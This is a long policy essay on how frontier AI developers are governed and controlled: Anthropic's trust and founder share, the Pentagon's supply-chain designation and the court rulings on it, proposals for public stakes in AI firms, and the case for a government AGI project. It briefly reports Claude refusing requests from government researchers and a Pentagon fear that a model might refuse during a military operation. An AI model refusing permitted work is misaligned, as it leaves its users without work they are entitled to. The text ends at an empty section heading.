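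No state official has the authority over Anthropic that the attorneys general had over OpenAI, because Anthropic was never a charity. Regulators can still enforce the laws that apply to every business.

Public benefit status isn't necessarily permanent either. Delaware used to require a two-thirds shareholder vote to give it up, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough unless the company's charter requires more. The board must also propose the change. At Anthropic, the trust's directors could refuse to propose it, which makes the status safer there than at a company whose founder controls both the board and the vote. CNBC reported in 2025 that Musk's xAI, which began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, had given up that status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI and accusing it of abandoning its public purpose.

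### Can a controlling founder protect the public?

Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 percent of the votes at Meta, according to Webull, and Musk has an even larger majority at SpaceX. Neither company has a trust that chooses directors. Either man could postpone a profitable model indefinitely or release a dangerous one over the other shareholders' objections, and they couldn't vote him out. At each company, the public's protection depends on one person's judgment and on whether he keeps the same views for decades.

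Investors sometimes want a company to be more careful. For years, activist shareholders tried to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, but the company resisted, and Zuckerberg's votes protected it from them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, The Straits Times reports. In an ordinary company, those shareholders might still have lost, but managers would have had more reason to listen.

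Anthropic spreads founder control among seven people, who have to persuade each other, so it is harder for one of them to change the company's direction on a whim. But they have worked together for years and left OpenAI together, so they may well share blind spots.

There is little evidence that founder control lowers stock returns. Lichtenberg reports that the finance professor Jay Ritter found that technology companies with unequal voting shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while companies with a single class of shares trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that founder control improves a business, because the founders of the most promising companies are best placed to insist on it. Ritter also measured only returns to shareholders, not harm to anyone else.

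### Why DeepMind couldn't become independent

Google's main AI laboratory has a parent company instead of outside investors. DeepMind's founders sold their London company to Google in 2014 and later tried to regain some independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. One idea was a structure used by nonprofits, because the founders thought that a single company shouldn't control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring. According to the newspaper, DeepMind told its staff that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review its work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its research teams.

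A wealthy parent company has advantages for safety. Google could pay for years of research without asking DeepMind to sell shares or find customers, so DeepMind had less reason to rush out products. But the parent can take that freedom away when its priorities change, and the laboratory's managers have no vote to stop it.

DeepMind's founders asked for legal independence after they had sold the company. By then, they had only their continued work to offer Google, which already owned everything else. Anthropic's founders set up their trust before the company became one of the most valuable in the world, when investors could accept the terms or decline to invest. Google accepted Anthropic shares without ordinary voting rights, although it had refused to loosen its control of DeepMind. An investor that never had control gives up much less by accepting such terms than a parent company does by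 making a subsidiary independent.

### Are insiders better guardians than investors?

Anthropic argues that some of its decisions will affect people far beyond the company, and that directors need the right incentives to weigh the public's interests when making them. Shareholders get most of the benefit when a risky release succeeds but bear only part of the harm when it goes wrong. Trustees with no shares don't have that incentive to take risks. Each founder owns shares worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, but the founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings.

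Anthropic has already passed up some revenue. Besides holding back Mythos, it chose not to build image and video generators so that it could devote computing power to research and safety, according to the prospectus. These decisions support the founders' claim that they care about more than profit. But Anthropic made them before the founders had their special share, so they aren't evidence that the company needed it.

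The founders' critics can reply that protection from investors doesn't make a company accountable to the public. Members of the public who distrust Anthropic's leaders can't vote them out. The trustees choose their own successors, and they can't dismiss the founders from the company that holds the Class F share. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, the prospectus warns that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

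Another critique, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, calls Anthropic's governance weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. The founders' share reduces investors' influence, but it doesn't make the governance more transparent, and it gives more power to the people the trust oversees.

The public did not elect investors to protect humanity either. A pension fund may represent millions of people, but only as savers. Taking votes away from investors is therefore a smaller loss to democracy than it first appears. The greater loss is of outsiders who could sometimes ask awkward questions, as Meta's shareholders did, because no one representing the public replaces them.

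The trust could fill that gap if its members had the knowledge and independence to challenge the founders. Mowshowitz sees it as a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. None of the four trustees in October 2026 was known for AI safety research, although Anthropic lists that field first among the expertise it wants. Paul Christiano, who is known for such research, was a trustee in 2023 and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

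Anthropic could make the trust more accountable without giving investors more power. It could let an outside institution, such as a scientific academy, appoint one or two trustees. It could also pay for staff who answer only to the trust and examine the company's safety tests directly.

### What has the flotation tested?

Anthropic's November 2026 flotation showed that investors will put enormous sums into a developer they can't control. They bought shares even though the prospectus said they generally couldn't affect a shareholder vote or the election of directors "regardless of how they vote". This weakens OpenAI's 2024 argument that it had to give investors ordinary shares without unusual restrictions. But Anthropic's buyers did get an uncapped claim on its income, so the flotation doesn't show that investors would have accepted OpenAI's old profit caps.

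It is less clear how well the structure protects Anthropic from financial pressure. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking for patience as it burns through billions of dollars. Mowshowitz is more optimistic, citing a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and a reserve of $131 billion. That reserve would easily pay for the $20 billion delay in the example. But Anthropic has promised to spend about six times its reserve on computing power. If its sales fell short, it would have to raise more money, and new lenders or investors could demand changes even without the votes to impose them.

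Amodei did postpone the next round of pretraining, but he made that decision himself, so the trust didn't have to oppose anyone. There is no public sign that the trust's directors have ever outvoted the founders on a release, that the trustees have removed a director for neglecting safety, or that the founders have tried to overrule the trust. No court has decided what Anthropic's public benefit duty requires of its directors when a model is dangerous.

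## How much control can a government gain without taking over a company?

A developer's directors have to deal with the government, no matter who chooses them. The government may be a customer, it decides which technology the developer can export, and it can give the developer orders in an emergency. Soft nationalization means growing state control of private developers through contracts, orders, security rules or part-ownership, without a takeover.

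Kalash argues that nationalization usually begins with a government gaining some control over companies without taking them over, and that this has already happened in AI. He counts subsidies and public computing power as forms of this control, along with equity stakes and national-security vetoes. That definition is broad, because a subsidy may give officials no say over a model, while a veto over its release would give them a great deal. It would be better to measure control by what each tool lets the government force a company to do.

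### The tools, from weakest to strongest

| Tool in the United States | What the government can compel | What it can't compel |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Nothing in law | Anything a company decides to stop doing |
| Procurement terms | Conditions on the systems it buys | A sale on those conditions |
| Security designation | A supplier's removal from government contracts | Work from that supplier, or a boycott by private customers |
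| Export controls | A licence before listed technology goes abroad | A company's choice of what to build for customers at home |
| Defense Production Act | Priority for government orders | Probably not a new product made to order |
| Part-ownership | Whatever the votes and contracts attached to the shares allow | Anything beyond those rights |
| Full takeover | Any lawful decision about the company | A transfer without compensation, or continued work by the staff |

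The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 agreed to internal controls, outside audits and security measures, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. No court can enforce those promises, but a company that breaks them may worry about its contracts and export licences, so the accord gives the president some influence. In October, Gizmodo reported that Trump had named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". The appointment gives the White House another channel to the companies but no new legal power over them.

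Procurement terms work well for controlling a company that depends on government contracts, but less well for controlling frontier developers, which sell mostly to businesses and the public and can give up a government sale.

Export controls can stop a company selling chips abroad, and could do the same for model weights. The Biden administration issued a rule covering the weights of the most powerful closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. A government can also grant an export licence in exchange for something else it wants. Kalash notes that the US government has experimented with taking a share of the revenue from chip exports.

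The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. Wilful refusal is a crime. The Pentagon could probably use the Act to get chips, or a model that a developer already sells, ahead of other customers. It is much less clear that the Act could make a developer remove restrictions from a model or train a different one. Commerce Department regulations generally let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. The Pentagon could argue that a limit on military use isn't a regular term of sale.

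A president would almost certainly need a new law to take over a company outright. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even though he argued that a strike would endanger troops in Korea. The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, which normally means the market price. For Anthropic that would be about $1.5 trillion at its offering price, or roughly a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year. Weaker tools such as regulation are much cheaper, because the government usually owes no compensation when a rule merely reduces a company's profits.

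### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest first-hand account of how the relationship broke down, and it relies mostly on undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means letting an AI system select and kill targets without human control.

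In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a clause that would let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Amodei defended them in emails to the Pentagon's Emil Michael, writing that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

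Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If that was true, the dispute was mainly about residual control, which the Pentagon's clause would have given to the department. The department's lawyers would usually have been the first to judge what was lawful.

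### From a deadline to a boycott

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and the Pentagon's partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The California district court pointed out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

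Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as their own accounting. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began cutting off access within days.

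The formal paperwork followed on 3 March, when Hegseth made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief to the federal appeals court in Washington. He relied on a four-page memo from Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic can't see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

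On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He is unlikely to have done this if he believed the company was likely to sabotage American forces. The email fits better with the Pentagon using the designation to pressure Anthropic in a negotiation.

A government's threat can have much of its effect before a judge decides whether it was legal. In court, the government's lawyers retreated from Hegseth's announcement, saying that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and even as a general tool for writing military software, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But contractors couldn't have known this in February, and many would have had good reason to drop Anthropic rather than risk their own contracts. Anthropic told the appeals court that it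 could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Why two courts disagreed

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth's designation in that case rested on a 2010 procurement law about the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a military system, and Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition. The law also didn't authorise Hegseth to ban contractors from dealing with Anthropic in unrelated business. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier.

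In April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation while the case went on, describing the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk" to one private company. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the designation rested on a 2018 law covering the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage or manipulate a system. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

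Anthropic can't alter an installed model, but it decides during training what the model will refuse to do. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear a refusal during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence for this included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and a claim that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms.

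Both pieces of evidence look weaker in the California record. The refusals there involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. According to the record, an Anthropic executive also questioned Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit, however, asked only whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable, a test the government can easily pass. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

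After the two rulings, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from work on its contracts, but Lin's permanent injunction still protects Anthropic from the wider boycott. Contractors can generally keep using Claude in unrelated parts of their business. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. He bases this on only three major cases since 2018.

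The September ruling could affect other developers because they all train their models to refuse some requests, and the Pentagon could make a similar argument about any of them. Anthropic objects in its petition that the ruling extends a law meant for hostile foreign actors to "every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* also says the government could use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way.

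### Who was overriding whom?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces under laws that Congress writes, but nobody elected Amodei. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes a more careful version of this argument. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of technology that a mission depends on.

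Michael's testimony supports that worry. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the two limits. If his account is right, a commander might have had to phone a supplier in the middle of an attack. The Pentagon had good reason to reject such an arrangement.

Anthropic's defenders argue that the government coerced a supplier. When a company refuses to sell its product for some purpose, the government can still buy elsewhere. Hegseth himself said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The government could have ended the contract and accepted Amodei's offer of help without taking further action.

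Each side is right about a different part of the dispute. The Pentagon was entitled to insist on its terms and Anthropic to turn them down, but the Pentagon became coercive when it tried to cut Anthropic off from private customers whose business had nothing to do with the military. The complaint about a veto would be much stronger if only one company could supply the technology, because its refusal would leave the government with no alternative. Congress could also pass a law on the two contested uses, so that neither a defence secretary nor a chief executive had the final say.

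The pressure didn't get the Pentagon the clause it wanted from Anthropic. By April, according to news reports in the California record, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the company's Mythos model. A government will find it hard to boycott a frontier developer for long when some of its agencies want that developer's latest model.

### Proposals for public shares

Senator Bernie Sanders, Trump and Sam Altman have suggested that the public should own part of the AI industry, but their ideas differ greatly in scale.

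| Proposal | Size | Voting power | Use of the income | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | None given | None specified; his model is Intel, where the government has no board seat | "For the country" | A remark in an interview |
| OpenAI | 5% of OpenAI; in Altman's wider plan, 5% of each of six companies | No terms announced | A fund that shares AI's gains with Americans | Reported talks, no deal |
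| Sanders | 50%, through a tax on AI companies' shares | Half the votes, if a company has one class of shares and the tax takes those | A public fund to deal with AI's harmful effects | A proposal, not law |
| Kalash | Small, such as 1, 2 or 5% | Capped or suspended | Computing power, retraining, schools, energy, perhaps a dividend | A published proposal |

When TIME asked Trump whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might." He had said in June that officials would look into the idea. According to CoinGape, a source told Reuters in July that Anthropic hadn't discussed government ownership with the administration.

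OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). The stake would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking in the autumn. Hill and Menke's *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* describes a wider plan from Altman in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI would each contribute 5 percent. Together those stakes would be worth about $800 billion.

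Hill and Menke object that the fund would run out. Suppose it sold a tenth of its original shares each year while the price rose by 10 percent a year. In billions of dollars, it would raise

80 × (1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1¹⁰) ≈ 1,400

over ten years, and would then have nothing left. They prefer a permanent fund that keeps renewing itself, like Norway's, which holds about $2.2 trillion. If the $800 billion fund grew at the same 10 percent but spent only its gains, it could pay out $80 billion a year, or roughly $235 for each American. Hill and Menke consider even Sanders's 50 percent too little, but they compare the proposals with the whole federal government's need for money, which is a very demanding test for shares in one industry.

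How much power a 50 percent stake gives a government depends on how the company is set up. If the government took half of Anthropic's Class A shares, it would have only about 25 percent of the general votes because of the founders' special share, and the trust would still choose most of the directors. At a company with one class of shares, the same stake would bring the government very close to full control.

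Sanders's plan also faces a legal obstacle that OpenAI's offer avoids. A company can give shares away, and the government can buy them, as it did at Intel. If Congress took half the shares of a few named companies, the owners would probably argue that this was a taking of property, not a tax, and that the government had to compensate them.

Kalash presents his smaller stakes as part of a bargain in which AI companies get public computing power, energy infrastructure or contracts, and the public gets something in return. That could include benefits other than money, such as cheap computing power for universities, research access to models, or safety testing. He also expects companies to see a small public stake as political insurance against tougher regulation or a break-up, which is a good reason to be suspicious when a company offers one.

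### A tenth of Intel, but no seat on its board

The US government's investment in Intel, the American chipmaker, gave it income rights but very little formal control. In August 2025 it put in $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of the company's shares. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. On paper, the stake was worth as much as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion in October 2026, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

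The government had influence over Intel before it owned any of the company. About two weeks before the deal that gave the government its stake, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. Intel also depended on federal grants and trade policy. The government's special share in U.S. Steel is the reverse of its Intel stake, since it gives the government a say over plant closures but no claim on profits.

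The Intel deal is one of 43 involving shares or warrants that the government has announced since Trump's second term began. Analysts told Mint that the legal authority for many of them is untested. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that the government has many dealmakers but no chief investment officer. A stake in OpenAI would become part of a portfolio that nobody is clearly responsible for managing.

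### Shareholder, customer and regulator at once

Suppose the government owns 5 percent of a developer worth $1.4 trillion. Tests suggest that the developer's next model could help attackers, and a regulator considers ordering a six-month delay that would reduce the company's value by 10 percent. The government would lose $7 billion on its shares, and the Pentagon, as a customer, might want the model as soon as possible. Only the government's role as regulator gives it a clear reason to put the danger to the public first.

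Making the shares non-voting wouldn't change this, because the government would lose the same $7 billion. It would be valuable only for preventing officials from using their votes to interfere with the company, for example to change a chatbot's answers on politics.

Much of this conflict of interest exists without a shareholding, because the government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits in federal tax. Owning 5 percent of a company would raise the government's share of each extra dollar of taxable profit from 21 cents to about 25. A shareholding is still worse than a tax in some ways. The tax applies to every company, while a stake in one developer gives the government a reason to favour it over its competitors. Equal stakes in all the large developers would remove that reason, but officials could still want to protect them from newcomers. Share prices can also fall on the day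 a regulator acts, which makes the cost of the decision visible to everyone.

An independent fund would help more than non-voting shares alone. Kalash would keep the shares away from any ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI. The fund's managers would have a purely financial task, and independent regulators and courts would apply the same safety and liability rules to every company. Government contracts would stay open to competition. A regulator could then order a delay without having to explain the resulting loss to its own finance department.

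But the president and Congress would still have power over both the fund and the regulator, and they would care about the $7 billion. Voters would care too if the money paid for schools or a yearly cheque. Norway largely avoids this problem because its fund invests only abroad, where the Norwegian government doesn't regulate the companies. An American fund set up to own American AI developers can't do the same. It could gradually sell its AI shares and buy a broad mix of other investments, which would reduce the conflict of interest but also give the public a smaller share of any future gains from AI.

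The conflict would be worst if the developer were about to fail. A government that had invested in the company and used its models in public services would be strongly tempted to rescue it. Kalash wants a rule against automatic rescues, backed by contracts that keep critical public services running. An independent party would hold safety documents or essential parts of the model in escrow, so the government could keep a service going without bailing out the shareholders.

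None of these safeguards would have prevented the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Trump and Hegseth used purchasing and security law to put pressure on the company without owning any shares in it. A 5 percent public stake, worth about $75 billion at Anthropic's offering price, might have made them hesitate, because a successful boycott would have cost the public money. It might also have let them threaten to sell the shares. A fund's rules could forbid politically motivated sales, but only Congress and the courts can limit how officials use their purchasing and security powers.

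## Would a government project be more competent or safer than a company?

A government with its own frontier laboratory would hold the weights and decide what to train, so it wouldn't have to bargain with a supplier over what a model refuses to do, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Supporters of such a project usually have in mind the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

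### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in 2024, in the chapter *IV. The Project* of *Situational Awareness*. He thought a lead of a few months in superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could decide a war. He argued that foreign spies would therefore make stealing the model weights their top priority, and that no private company could keep them out. In his view, the intelligence agencies would have to vet and monitor the researchers, and the government would have to guard the data centres.

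Aschenbrenner also wanted to end the race between American companies, because a single project could use part of the country's lead to proceed more cautiously. He argued that only a chain of command that answers to voters should control such a weapon. American courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the government for generations, he wrote, while the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested."

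He was confident that the companies would be worse than a government project, but not that the project would be competent. He expected one to exist by 2027 or 2028, probably as a joint venture or a set of defence contracts, with the leading laboratories merging more or less voluntarily. By late 2026 the government had only reached a voluntary accord with the companies, but his deadline hasn't passed.

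In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal the top one of its 32 recommendations. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. According to eWeek, the commission also asked for a "DX rating" for AI projects, the higher of two priority levels for defence orders. The rating would let these projects buy chips and equipment ahead of most other military programmes. The commission hoped to work with the companies rather than take them over.

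In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should take over AI companies. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Outsiders can't tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to impress investors, and Ackerman thinks the companies are unfit to be in charge either way.

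Ackerman's criticism of Anthropic's draft bill is weaker. The bill would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to harm up to 50 people, but a threshold for blocking a release doesn't excuse a company from liability for smaller harms.

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, adds that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over their companies. Paying the owners nothing would conflict with the Constitution's rule on compensation. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes a less direct use of the Act, in which the government leaves the companies' shares alone but takes so much of the supply of advanced chips that nobody outside its own project can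 train a frontier model. She notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this without Congress.

Ackerman also objects that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state. Nationalizing the companies under a defence law would complete that process unless Congress placed them outside the Pentagon's control.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders argue that both companies began as alternatives to corporate AI and then gave in to the same market incentives. A takeover after a financial collapse would at least be cheap. Investors bought Anthropic's shares eagerly in November, though, so the markets haven't rejected that company. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that even Sam Altman has said he long thought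 a government project might be a better way to build AGI, though he added that it seemed unlikely.

### What the Manhattan Project shows

The American atomic bomb project began badly. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, and the government formed a committee. According to Situational Awareness, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was feasible, but the American committee ignored its report for months. A full-scale effort started only in December 1941.

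The Army took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, at a total cost of about $2 billion in 1940s dollars. But companies and a university did much of the work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for a fee of one dollar, other companies ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos. The project is good evidence that a government can direct the expertise of companies and universities when it has money and a sense of emergency. It is much weaker evidence about whether civil servants could do the engineering themselves.

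The physicists could also tell whether they had succeeded, since a bomb either explodes or it doesn't. A model can pass every test and still be dangerous, so an AI project could wrongly believe it had succeeded.

The Manhattan Project also had little democratic oversight. Roosevelt's officials hid it from nearly all of Congress. When Harry Truman, who led a Senate committee on wartime spending, asked about it, the Secretary of War told him to stop, and he agreed. Truman got his first full briefing in April 1945, after he had become president. Voters had elected the president, but almost nobody below him could question whether the project was wise.

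### Do state-owned companies perform worse?

A large body of research supports the expectation that a government would run a laboratory badly. In *From State to Market* (2001), the economists William Megginson and Jeffry Netter surveyed research on privatization and concluded that private companies are generally more efficient and more profitable than comparable state-owned ones. One study they covered compared 61 companies in 18 countries before and after privatization, and found that sales, profits, investment and output per worker typically rose.

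Governments often sell their healthiest companies first, which makes the results look better. Many also opened the market to competitors at about the same time, so ownership wasn't the only thing that changed. Megginson and Netter discuss these problems and still find the overall pattern convincing.

Later reviews are more mixed. Saul Estrin and colleagues (2009) looked at former communist countries and China and found that selling state firms to foreign owners usually raised productivity, while selling them to domestic owners did so less reliably. Germà Bel and colleagues (2010) pooled studies of water supply and rubbish collection and found no systematic saving from private provision. In 2015 Holger Mühlenkamp re-examined the kind of evidence used in the 2001 survey and concluded that it doesn't establish a general private advantage.

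These results may not apply to frontier AI, for two reasons. First, the researchers measured profit and cost, and a laboratory that spent an extra three months looking for dangerous behaviour would look inefficient by those measures. Hart and colleagues' model predicts that private owners have a stronger drive to cut costs, which is useful at a steelworks but could be dangerous at an AI laboratory. Second, most of the companies studied sold familiar things such as phone calls, steel or electricity, whereas a government AI project might have nothing to sell.

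The political interference seen in state-owned companies would probably carry over to a government AI project. In his essay for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer quotes reports by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which describe "politically motivated" meddling in state-owned companies and warn that politicians can use these companies for patronage. The meddling comes from officials' incentives rather than from what the company produces, and control of a frontier model would tempt officials far more than control of a railway.

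### Technical work and hiring

Competence covers several different abilities, and a government can have some of them without the others.

| Case | Dates | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1945 under the Army | About $2 billion | A working bomb in three years; Soviet spies stole the design |
| Atomic Energy Commission | 1947–1975 | About $2.5 billion a year in the mid-1960s | Promoted and policed nuclear power until Congress abolished it |
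| HealthCare.gov | 2011–2014 | About $840 million | Failed at launch, worked two months later |
| UK AI Security Institute | Since 2023 | £100 million to start | Tests frontier models but doesn't build them |

None of the leading frontier developers is a government agency, so there is no direct evidence of how well a government would do the technical work. American national laboratories run some of the world's fastest supercomputers, including El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which cost about $600 million and has roughly 44,000 processors. But a private company built El Capitan, and AI companies now operate data centres many times larger.

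Britain's AI institute is the best recent example of a technically able public agency. It grew out of a government taskforce and opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its chief scientist, which is evidence that able researchers will work for a government. By the end of 2024 it had tested unreleased models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it gives away its testing software.

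But testing a model takes a tiny fraction of the staff and money needed to build one. The institute was also able to test those models because the companies let it, and it has never had to keep a huge training run going for months.

Hiring for a full project would be harder. The ordinary American federal pay scale stops just under $200,000 a year, and leading AI researchers earn many times that. The government could get around this by hiring through contractors, which run most of the national laboratories and can pay above the scale. Some researchers would also accept less money to work on what they considered a national emergency.

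Security clearances may be the bigger obstacle. They normally require American citizenship, and many of the best researchers at American AI companies come from other countries, above all China. The Manhattan Project relied on refugees, including Enrico Fermi from Italy and Hans Bethe from Germany, while the United States was at war with both countries. A modern project would have to take comparable risks with Chinese-born scientists or do without them.

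### Procurement and money

HealthCare.gov, the American government's website for buying health insurance, opened on 1 October 2013, and six people managed to enrol that day. The health department had spread the work over 60 contracts without making any one person clearly responsible for the whole system. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the main contract had grown from $56 million to more than $209 million.

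A small team that included engineers from Silicon Valley then repaired the site in about two months, and by the following spring more than five million people had used it to choose a plan. So the government could get the skills it needed quickly, but only after it had failed in public. Learning through failure is acceptable with a website, but it would be a poor way to learn to protect model weights, because nobody can retrieve them once a thief has copied them.

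A government AI project would also require far more purchasing than a website does. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The federal figures in the table are approximate.

| | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Regular Pentagon budget | 850 billion |
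| The four companies' planned capital spending | 725 billion |
| All federal research and development | 200 billion |
| Manhattan or Apollo project at its peak, as a share of today's economy | 100 billion |
| NASA | 25 billion |
| National Science Foundation | 9 billion |

Aschenbrenner calculated that each of the two historic projects took 0.4 percent of national output in its most expensive year, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The four companies plan to spend about seven times that amount, and 29 times NASA's budget.

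The comparison exaggerates what a government project would need, because the companies are also building ordinary cloud services and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. A single project could do without the duplicated data centres of five competing developers, and it could rent computing power, as Anthropic does. But even $150 billion a year would be three-quarters of what the federal government spends on research. Congress could find the money, since it appropriated trillions within weeks when Covid arrived, but legislators would have to be comparably alarmed every year.

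The Pentagon's AI contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have so far been worth $200 million each. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* calls that sum "chump change" by defence standards.

### Keeping secrets

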